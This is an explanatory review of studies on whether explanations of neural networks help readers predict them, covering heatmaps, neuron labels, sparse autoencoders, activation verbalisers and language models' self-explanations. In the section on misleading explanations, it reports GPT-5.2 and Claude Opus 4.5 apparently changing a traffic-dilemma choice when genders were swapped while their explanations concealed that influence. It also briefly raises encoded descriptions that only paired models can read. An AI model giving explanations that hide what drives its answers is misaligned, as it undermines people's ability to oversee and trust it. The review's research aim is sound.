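In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues tested six kinds of heatmap on three image tasks with 1,150 online participants. In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. In the third, a standard network classified photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which it often confused.

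Each person was in one of eight groups. Six groups saw heatmaps from different methods, and one saw no heatmaps. The last saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the network, to check whether any heatmap would help by making people pay more attention. After screening, each group had about 30 people per task.

Participants studied five photographs with the network's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new photographs without heatmaps. They did this three times and could look back at the examples. Colin and colleagues used separate groups to avoid the practice effects that were possible in Hase and Bansal's design.

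The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Not based on the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
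| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |

The largest gain was in the husky task, where Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of the image, raised accuracy by 21 points, a normalised gain of 0.54. Half of the network's outputs in this task were wrong, so recognising the animals would not have been enough to predict them. A reader who saw the heatmap repeatedly cover the background could work out that the network relied on it, and use that to predict outputs for new photographs.

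The best methods improved people's predictions by about 10 points on leaves, but this result is harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues did not control for what people knew about leaves, because they expected laypeople to know very little. But the heatmaps may have taught people how the two families differ, and that knowledge would help them predict a network that is usually right.

No method helped with foxes. Grad-CAM had the highest accuracy for huskies and wolves and the lowest for foxes, so a method's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

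Deletion scores, a common measure of faithfulness, didn't predict which heatmaps would be useful. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best. Baer and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the heatmaps also differ in how they look and how much of the image they cover. When Baer and colleagues varied only accuracy, large errors clearly made people's predictions worse. So accuracy matters, but a deletion score seems a poor way to choose between existing methods. Baer and colleagues also describe a study by Kares and colleagues that compared three heatmap methods on photographs. The best method differed depending on whether it was judged by participants' ratings, tests of their understanding or automatic scores.

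Colin and colleagues think the fox heatmaps failed because a heatmap shows which parts of an image matter without showing what about them matters. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, their shape or something else. To test this idea, the researchers automatically measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task. Heatmaps were less useful when those regions looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but there were only three tasks, and they also differed in other ways. For example, the husky network had an obvious bias, while nobody knew of a simple rule behind the fox network's mistakes.

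### Choosing between several explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked people to identify a model's output from its explanations. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with four heatmaps, each explaining a different possible species, and chose the species they thought the model had predicted. The researchers left out the species names so that people could not rely on what they knew about birds. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

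With Grad-CAM, participants identified the model's output 69% of the time when the model was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong. With BagNet, a model designed to be interpretable, the figures were 50% and 30%. BagNet adds up the evidence in each heatmap and outputs the species with the highest total, so participants only had to find the heatmap with the strongest colours. They still found this difficult, presumably because the heatmaps for the leading species looked similar.

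Kim and colleagues did not include a group without explanations. They argue that such a group would have had nothing to base an answer on, so chance is a reasonable comparison for this task. But people saw an explanation of the output they had to identify, so a good score could come from label leakage.

In another task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Depending on the explanation method, they accepted 66 to 76% of the correct bird predictions and 54 to 67% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust a model even when it is wrong. The study can't establish this without a comparison group, since people might have accepted just as many wrong predictions without explanations. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no explanation already tended to expect the AI to be right.

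Kim and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of a new photograph with image patches from their training data. These explanations rely on readers seeing the same similarities as the model, but people's similarity ratings correlated at only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. With ProtoTree, participants choosing among four species picked the correct one 34% of the time. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the tree format was probably not what confused them.

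*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this test was unsuitable for prototype models. It asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which can differ greatly from person to person, and it hid the activation values that the models use to reach their outputs. Hiding these values may have made the models look worse than they are. Colin and colleagues object that Kim and colleagues simplified some explanations to make them manageable. For example, people who used ProtoTree made only the last two decisions in a tree with 511 decision points. This simplification may have made the models look better than they are.

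Automatic scores were no more useful here than in the experiments by Colin and colleagues. People's confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM heatmap covered the object in the photograph. People still wanted explanations, and on average they said they would choose a model without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, with the higher figure for risky uses such as autonomous driving.

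### When do explanations improve prediction?

Explanations are most likely to help people predict a model when its behaviour can be reduced to a rule they can apply themselves. People could multiply two numbers to predict an apartment price, or check the background of a photograph to predict "wolf". Most people could not use even eight numbers well, and a linear text classifier may have a weight for every word in its vocabulary. The best evidence is on the number of features, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied it while keeping the apartments and estimates the same.

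The explanation also has to supply the part of the rule that readers are missing. The location was enough for the husky network, because anyone who looks at the background can see snow, but it wasn't enough for the foxes. People who saw the accurate heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment also had to discover part of the rule themselves, and many never did.

Having the explanation on screen while predicting can help, as it did with the mushroom decision tree that Rawshan and colleagues tested. The list of words for BERT shows that people can also use an explanation from memory if it is short and the task requires only part of the model's rule.

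Finally, an explanation helps little when people can already predict the classifier's output. The husky task left more room for improvement because half of the outputs were wrong and people's knowledge of the animals misled them.

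## Do descriptions of a model's internal parts help people predict what those parts do?

Some explanations describe a part of a neural network rather than its final output. A neural network passes its input through layers of small computing elements called units or neurons. Each unit produces a number, its activation, for every image or piece of text. A unit in an image classifier might have a high activation for photographs of dogs' faces and a low one for most other photographs. A good description of the unit should let a reader predict its activation for a new photograph.

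Many units respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have units. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. They often find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope that each direction corresponds to one concept. Researchers usually call these directions "features", a different meaning from the features of an input, such as a borrower's age.

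The simplest way to describe a unit or direction is to show the real images or texts that activate it most. Feature visualisation creates a synthetic image instead, usually by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the activation. A person or a language model can also write a label, such as "dogs' faces".

### Choosing the image that activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared how well synthetic images and photographs help people predict what activates a unit in Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50%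 of the time.

The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. With no reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who already knew about such networks did not do significantly better than laypeople.

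These scores are high, but Borowski and colleagues designed the test to get the best performance possible. One of the two new photographs came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of understanding. Accuracy also depended on the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, it was 73% for photographs and about 64% for synthetic images.

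### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of feature visualisation could reply that this test did not measure the method's main advantage. Photographs of dogs' faces also contain dogs' eyes, so they can't show which of the two activates a unit, whereas a synthetic image might isolate the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different area. The square reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

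Each condition had 50 online participants. Participants were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with synthetic ones. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred except for the most important area all gave 66 to 67%. Every type of reference image helped a little, but synthetic images had no clear advantage over the others. The normalised gain from synthetic images was about 0.18, compared with about 0.64 in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment if guessing is the baseline there.

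People could beat chance without references because units often respond to the main object in a photograph. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been correct about 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the small gains. But the squares may have been too crude, because they had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and people tended to do better when the unit's activation differed more between the two copies.

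### Larger and newer vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models and found none whose units were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, which was by then almost ten years old. Units might be easier to understand in larger models, because having more units leaves less need for one unit to represent several things. The study used the two-photograph task, with 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all the models. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model.

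The 80% also applies only to extreme images. The researchers repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and was close to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further when the test photographs were even less extreme. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict in the harder tests.

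The harder photographs may have activated the unit for a different reason, which would make the reference images irrelevant to them. Separate peaks in the distribution of activations would have suggested this, but Zimmermann and colleagues found none. However, a unit that responds to several things could also have a smooth distribution. Even if the reason was different, the reference images still gave readers an incomplete picture of the unit.

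People can also do well on the two-photograph task by elimination. If the least activating references all show corn, they can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal little about what the unit responds to. People were still right 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

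The new baselines affect comparisons between models. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. After subtracting the baselines, Colin and colleagues found that ViT-B/32 scored higher, with a gain of about 26 points against 23 for ResNet-50. But the normalised gain is about 0.57 for both models, so the control removes ResNet-50's lead without showing that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

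### Scoring a written label by simulation

Testing units with people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated both the description and the test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model from OpenAI.

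Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which researchers call simulation scoring. The explained model first processes 50,000 texts, and GPT-4 receives the 20 that activate a given unit most, with the unit's activation for each token (a word or part of a word). GPT-4 then writes a short label for the unit. A separate copy of GPT-4, the simulator, sees the label and a text but not the real activations, and predicts the activation for every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations:

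r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

where aᵢ is the real activation for token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means that they are useless.

EleutherAI, a research group, discusses a unit that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose GPT-4 labels it "the word 'stop'". With invented activations for two short texts, the result might be:

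| | We | don't | stop | now | The | bus | stop | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The average is 1.25 for the real activations and 2.5 for the predicted ones. The top of the fraction is 75 and the bottom is √(87.5 · 150), about 114.6, so the score is 0.65. On the first text alone, the score would be 1. A test that includes only texts that strongly activate the unit would miss the label's mistake, because the mistake appears only with other uses of "stop".

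Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. They had a more demanding test as well, in which they replaced the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the explained model's output changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the unit's average activation)

This score is 1 if the predicted activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than always using the average activation. It shows whether the label captures the variation in activation that matters to the rest of the model. The score takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

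Most labels scored poorly. According to OpenAI's post of the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 units (about 0.3%) had labels that scored at least 0.8. Scores were also lower when the explained model was larger. The low scores might mean that the labels were poor, or that the units have no short description. Atkinson and Feucht report some evidence for the second explanation. In one layer, the average score for single units was 0.147 on the mixture of texts, but when the researchers searched for directions that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718.

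People preferred labels with higher scores, which suggests that the labels did not carry information in a form only GPT-4 could read. People also wrote better labels than GPT-4 and were better at predicting activations from a label. A low score can therefore result from GPT-4's poor predictions, because a person might have made better ones from the same label. People's preferences, like other ratings, are only weak evidence that high-scoring labels help them predict activations.

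### Labels that fit only the examples shown

A label can be too broad or too narrow. In EleutherAI's example, a unit activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it covers every text that activates the unit and many that don't. "'Stop' after 'don't'" has high precision, but it misses the cases with "won't". EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased towards recall, so the method tends to favour labels that are too broad.

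Labels based on the strongest examples may also fail for weaker ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a direction whose strongest activations all concern nuclear weapons, while weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. Another direction responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also to "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and to "enterprise" in a text about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. A reader who had seen only the strongest examples would confidently label either direction too narrowly.

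*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested some of the labels from Bills and colleagues more strictly, by treating each as a claim that the unit activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even for the labels with the best scores, the unit activated on 64% of the texts that its label covered (precision), and the label covered 50% of the texts that activated the unit (recall). When the researchers intervened on the units, they found little evidence that the units played the causal role their labels implied.

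The apparent meaning of a unit can also depend on which texts a researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that when they searched one dataset, the sentences that most activated a unit in BERT seemed to share a clear pattern, but the top sentences from another dataset had a different one. To take an invented example, a unit might seem to represent elections in a dataset of news and disappointment in a dataset of film reviews, and either label could fit all the examples that its author saw.

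Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences internally and partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow range of possible sentences. They distinguish patterns that hold across all inputs from those that hold only within one dataset or a small region of BERT's internal space, and they advise researchers to use several datasets. Using several datasets would reveal a label that works in only one of them, but not a label that fits the strongest examples in every dataset and fails for weaker ones.

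*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises human studies for a similar reason. Showing people the inputs that most activate a unit and asking whether the label fits does not test weaker activations, or whether other inputs that match the label also activate the unit. The paper instead had online workers mark whether a concept was present in various inputs, then correlated their answers with the unit's activations. This tests the label against the whole range of activations, but the workers only had to recognise the concept, not predict the unit's activations.

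Even a label that is correct for every input leaves out how the unit affects the rest of the model. OpenAI's example is a unit that activates on full stops. It could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or counting sentences. The label "full stops" would let a reader predict the unit's activation equally well in both cases, but not how switching the unit off would change the model's output.

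### Human tests of sparse autoencoders

If labels fail because units mix several concepts, people should find the directions from a sparse autoencoder easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* with 481 people and two image classifiers. Participants had to recognise what a set of strongly activating images had in common and find it in new images. They did better with learned directions than with single units, especially in deeper layers. This is good evidence that directions are easier to understand than units, at least for their strongest activations.

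*Capability ≠ Interpretability* then compared directions from six newer vision models, using two tasks designed to stop participants from answering by elimination. In one, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated the direction, with heatmaps showing where. They clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the direction to be active. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the most active spot scored 100. In the other task, participants described the direction in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis included 377 people.

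| Model | Trained on | Median click score | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score, and their descriptions of its directions agreed the least. The four general-purpose models, CLIP, SigLIP and the two DINO models, all scored below ViT-B, which is of similar size. A model's performance on standard vision tasks did not predict how well people understood it. Models whose directions were active in small, compact areas tended to be easier to understand, although Zimmermann and colleagues had found no such reliable link among single units.

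The click scores probably overstate understanding. Participants had to say where a direction was active but not whether it was active at all, so the task would not show if their idea of the direction was too broad. Some may also have clicked on the main object, which would often score above 50 if directions, like the units in the 2021 experiment, tend to respond to main objects. The comparison between models is more reliable, because everyone had the same task and the descriptions produced a similar ranking.

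For text, a small study with specialists had encouraging results. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read the labels of 30 directions from a sparse autoencoder, each paired with a passage of text, and rated how likely the direction was to activate on that passage. The directions activated on half of the passages. The experts' average ratings were correct for 27 of the 30 passages, and all three errors were activations the experts missed.

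This does test prediction, and 90% is far above the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers drew the 30 directions from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones. With 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. Averaging five people's ratings tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so a single expert might have done worse.

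Other recent studies ask people for their opinions instead of predictions, or use no human participants. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two researchers rate the plausibility of interpretations for 40 directions. One researcher's verdicts matched the automatic score's pass or fail for 38 directions, and the other's matched for 37. This supports using the score to predict which interpretations experts will find plausible, but neither researcher had to predict an activation. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses the two-image task with a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of people. This allows it to test 5,000 pairs of images for each combination of model and dataset, but its results describe what a language model can learn from the explanations.

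### Turning activations into text

A label describes a unit or direction across many inputs. Some newer methods instead describe all the activations in one layer at a single point in a text. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that in a natural language autoencoder, one model turns these activations into a written description and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

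This reward doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the two models could in principle settle on descriptions that only they can use. This problem resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations, in which highlighted words carry information that their reader would not suspect. To keep the text readable, the developers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then add a penalty during the main training.

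A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a description informs people. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions were enough to pick out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev did not take this as evidence that the descriptions were good. A fingerprint also identifies one person among thousands without describing them. Simple classifiers that used the activations directly sorted them into categories better than the method that produced the descriptions.

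Evaluations of these descriptions also need a baseline. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave the model that writes the descriptions only the original text. On some of the tasks that researchers had used to evaluate such methods, it did just as well without the activations. If a text is obviously about Paris, a description that mentions Paris might come from the text and reveal nothing about the internal state of the model being described.

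*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found tasks on which the descriptions did help. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a language model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. The model was given either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question that they tried. This suggests that the descriptions contained information that Qwen3-8B did not use when it answered from the text. The experiment doesn't show that a person could use the descriptions to predict what Qwen3-8B would do, because a language model read them and the questions were about texts and their writers.

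## Do a language model's own explanations help people predict it?

A language model explains itself in ordinary sentences, so readers don't have to learn what a heatmap or an activation means. These explanations clearly help other language models predict what the first model will answer. Whether they help people do the same is much less certain. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people's accuracy rose by only two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

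### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on two tasks. In the first, the models answered yes/no factual questions. In the second, they were given two replies to a user and chose the one they thought people had preferred. They explained each answer either before or after giving it. People judged what the explanations implied about follow-up questions in the first task, and GPT-4 did this in the second. On the second task, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other.

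The table shows how often the explained model gave the implied answer.

| Explained model | Explanation | Factual questions | Choice between replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Before the answer | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | After the answer | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | Before the answer | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | After the answer | 83.9% | 91.5% |

About one in five of the expectations people formed about factual questions were wrong. But these precision scores have no baseline, so they don't show how much the explanations helped.

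Chen and colleagues expected explaining first to work better, because the explanation is then part of the model's input when it answers. But the order changed the score by less than three points, and not always in the same direction. They suggest that explanations given before or after the answer may both differ from the model's internal reasoning, but say that this needs further experiments. GPT-4 scored about six points higher than GPT-3.5. The two models differ in more than size, so this doesn't establish that larger models explain themselves better.

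The explanations that people found most convincing were no better for predicting what the model would do. People rated four explanations of each answer for plausibility, and their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.02 with how often the model did what the explanation implied. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to give explanations people approve of may not make it more predictable. They rule out disagreement among the raters as the cause, since different people's ratings had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with each other. However, they checked each explanation against only a small number of follow-up questions, and the resulting noise pulls the correlation towards zero, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger.

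Both tasks had only two possible answers. Predictions of longer outputs are harder to test. Suppose a model's explanation is that it includes the names of people and places in its summaries. A reader who understood this could still write a summary that looks nothing like the model's, because many different summaries can contain the same names. Chen and colleagues suggested showing readers the model's real summary among fake ones that leave out the names, and asking them to pick the real one. Limpijankit and colleagues studied the problem in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), but Mayne and colleagues still consider it unsolved for their own measure.

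### Eighteen newer models

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test that included a baseline. They tested 18 models from five families: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4.5, Google's Gemini 3, and two that anyone can download, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model has to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave the company. The seventh consists of traffic dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed.

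The simulators were five language models. On average, explanations from all 18 models helped them. Simulators predicted 64 to 75% of answers correctly without explanations and 70 to 82% with them, depending on the model being explained. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain, which is the share of the simulators' errors that explanations removed, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

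More capable models did not always give better explanations. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose steadily from 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.36 for the largest. But the highest score, 0.37, went to one of the smaller Gemma models, with four billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.28, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.34. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models give poor explanations, but that size stops mattering once a model is modestly capable. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason made little or no difference.

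GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and by October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released successors to the models in this larger test. The successors may explain themselves better or worse, but the flat trend among the larger models gives little reason to expect an improvement just because the successors are more capable.

The gains also varied widely between subjects. Explanations helped most with diabetes, where the normalised gain was 0.43, and least with the traffic dilemmas, where it was 0.06. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made the simulators less accurate, and one Gemma model had a gain of −0.30. In a separate test with questions about social stereotypes, the two models tested had gains of only 0.09 and 0.03. Explanations may therefore be less informative when a question involves social values, although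 these datasets also differ from the medical ones in other ways.

The gain also depended on the simulator. The three weaker simulators predicted 65 to 68% of answers correctly without explanations and gained 11 to 12 points. The two stronger ones started at 78 to 79% and gained about 5 points. This is partly because the stronger simulators had less room to improve, but their normalised gains were also lower, at about 0.23 compared with 0.34. No people took part as simulators. A person might start below the weakest simulator or above the strongest, so the results don't reliably show how much a person would gain.

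### Explanations that mislead every simulator

In the traffic dilemma, a car could either hit a barrier, killing the people inside, or swerve and kill people who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 first chose the barrier, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into a crossing, and that the car should not deliberately hit pedestrians when it could hit the barrier. This reasoning applied equally after the men and women swapped places, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve. Its explanation had led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

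The switch suggests that gender influenced the choice and the explanation concealed it, but each model answered each question only once and might have answered some differently if asked again. In a different dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that its choice was arbitrary because the outcomes were equivalent. Chance is less likely when two models make the same switch, but a few striking pairs picked from 1,000 dilemmas could still be due to chance. Asking both versions many times would show whether gender affects the choice.

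Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. In the ten models for which they list results, this happened for 5.8 to 15.1% of predictions, with the highest rates for the smallest models. The name is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require the simulators to have been right beforehand, and without explanations they were wrong on 25 to 36% of questions. Some of the explanations counted as highly misleading therefore probably failed to correct a mistake rather than causing one.

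Mayne and colleagues also looked at which changes were linked to these failures. In the income data, simulators were about 1.6 times as likely to all be wrong when a person's level of education changed as when it stayed the same. Changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference. In the breast cancer data, failures were most strongly linked to changes in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. They conclude that most failures came from the difficulty of putting a complicated judgement into words rather than from an effort to hide social bias.

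The model's stated confidence may give readers some indication of how much its explanation will help them predict it. Simulators gained about 12 points when the explained model's stated confidence in its answer was high and 4.5 points when it was low. But low confidence was rare, and the pattern was inconsistent among the smaller models.

### Does a model know something about itself?

An explanation might help because it reveals something about the model, or just because it contains sensible remarks about the question. To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. If only the sensible remarks mattered, the replacements should have helped just as much.

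In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed to her salary and position, which were low for someone of her age and education. The changed question described someone with more education who had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted both answers correctly when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

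The table gives the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 0.043 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 | 0.030 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 | 0.027 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 0.017 |

A model's own explanations were more useful in every family, and none of the margins of error included zero. Mayne and colleagues argue that models therefore have some privileged self-knowledge, or information about themselves that outside observers lack. The Gemma models write no reasoning text before answering, and GPT-5.2 still had an advantage with its reasoning switched off, so the advantage cannot come only from repeating such text.

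The advantage is small. Explanations from other model families provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of what helped the simulators was not specific to the explained model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern with reasoning text. Text written by Meta's Llama 3 raised a simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when the simulator was predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting other models.

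The comparison also doesn't show that a model can explain itself better than a well-informed outsider could. The replacement explanations came from models explaining their own answers. Those models had not studied the other model's behavior or been asked to explain it. A fairer comparison would use an observer who had seen hundreds of the model's answers and then tried to describe what it relied on. If the model's own explanations still worked better, the case that it has privileged knowledge of itself would be much stronger.

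A model could also give informative explanations without any insight into its own processing. A doctor who believes that age is the main risk factor for a disease will mention age when explaining one diagnosis and give it a lot of weight in the next. The explanation helps to predict the next diagnosis because both come from the same belief, even if the doctor can't observe how that belief produces a decision. The same could be true when GPT-5.2 cites an employee's time at the company. Whether the model has insight into its own processing matters little to a reader who only wants to predict it.

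Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to show what would change their own answers. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, and then made a small edit meant to reverse its classification. The researchers gave the edited text back to the same model to check whether the classification changed as intended. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

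This test directly compares a claim about the model with the model's behaviour, but success may not require much self-knowledge. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would turn a positive review into a negative one for almost any reader, and a larger model is better both at writing such an edit and at classifying the result. When the models first had to identify the reasons for their answer, their edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important but changed the answer less often, so the explanations looked more human but described the model less well.

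### How much did people gain?

Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers, which makes their study the most direct evidence on whether self-explanations help human readers. Most of the volunteers used language models often. The study covered 50 questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up, and used explanations written both before and after the answer. With the explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

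People's accuracy rose for five of the seven kinds of question, stayed the same for one and fell for one, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. Overall, people made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Even if only one prediction in ten had changed between the two rounds, the margin of error would be slightly larger than this improvement. Like Hase and Bansal's study, this one had no control group to measure the effect of practice. The paper also describes the gains as "modest and uneven", which fits the evidence better.

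The language models appeared to gain far more than people did. Averaged over the three models being explained, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the language models could decline to make a prediction, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess.

This difference inflates the gains for language models. For example, GPT-4.1 attempted 64% of the questions without explanations and 81% with explanations that GPT-4 wrote before answering. Counting refusals as errors, its accuracy rose from 54% to 70%. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 84% to 86%. If it had tossed a coin for every question it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 72% to 79%, a gain of 7 points instead of 16. These figures are rough because GPT-4.1 attempted a different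 set of questions in each round. A few other rows in the published results must contain mistakes, since they report more correct predictions than attempts.

A gain of 7 points would still be larger than the human gain of 2. This doesn't show that language models use explanations better than people do, because the models were tested on many more questions and the human estimate is very uncertain. The headline comparison, 15 or 30 points against 2, also greatly exaggerates the gap.

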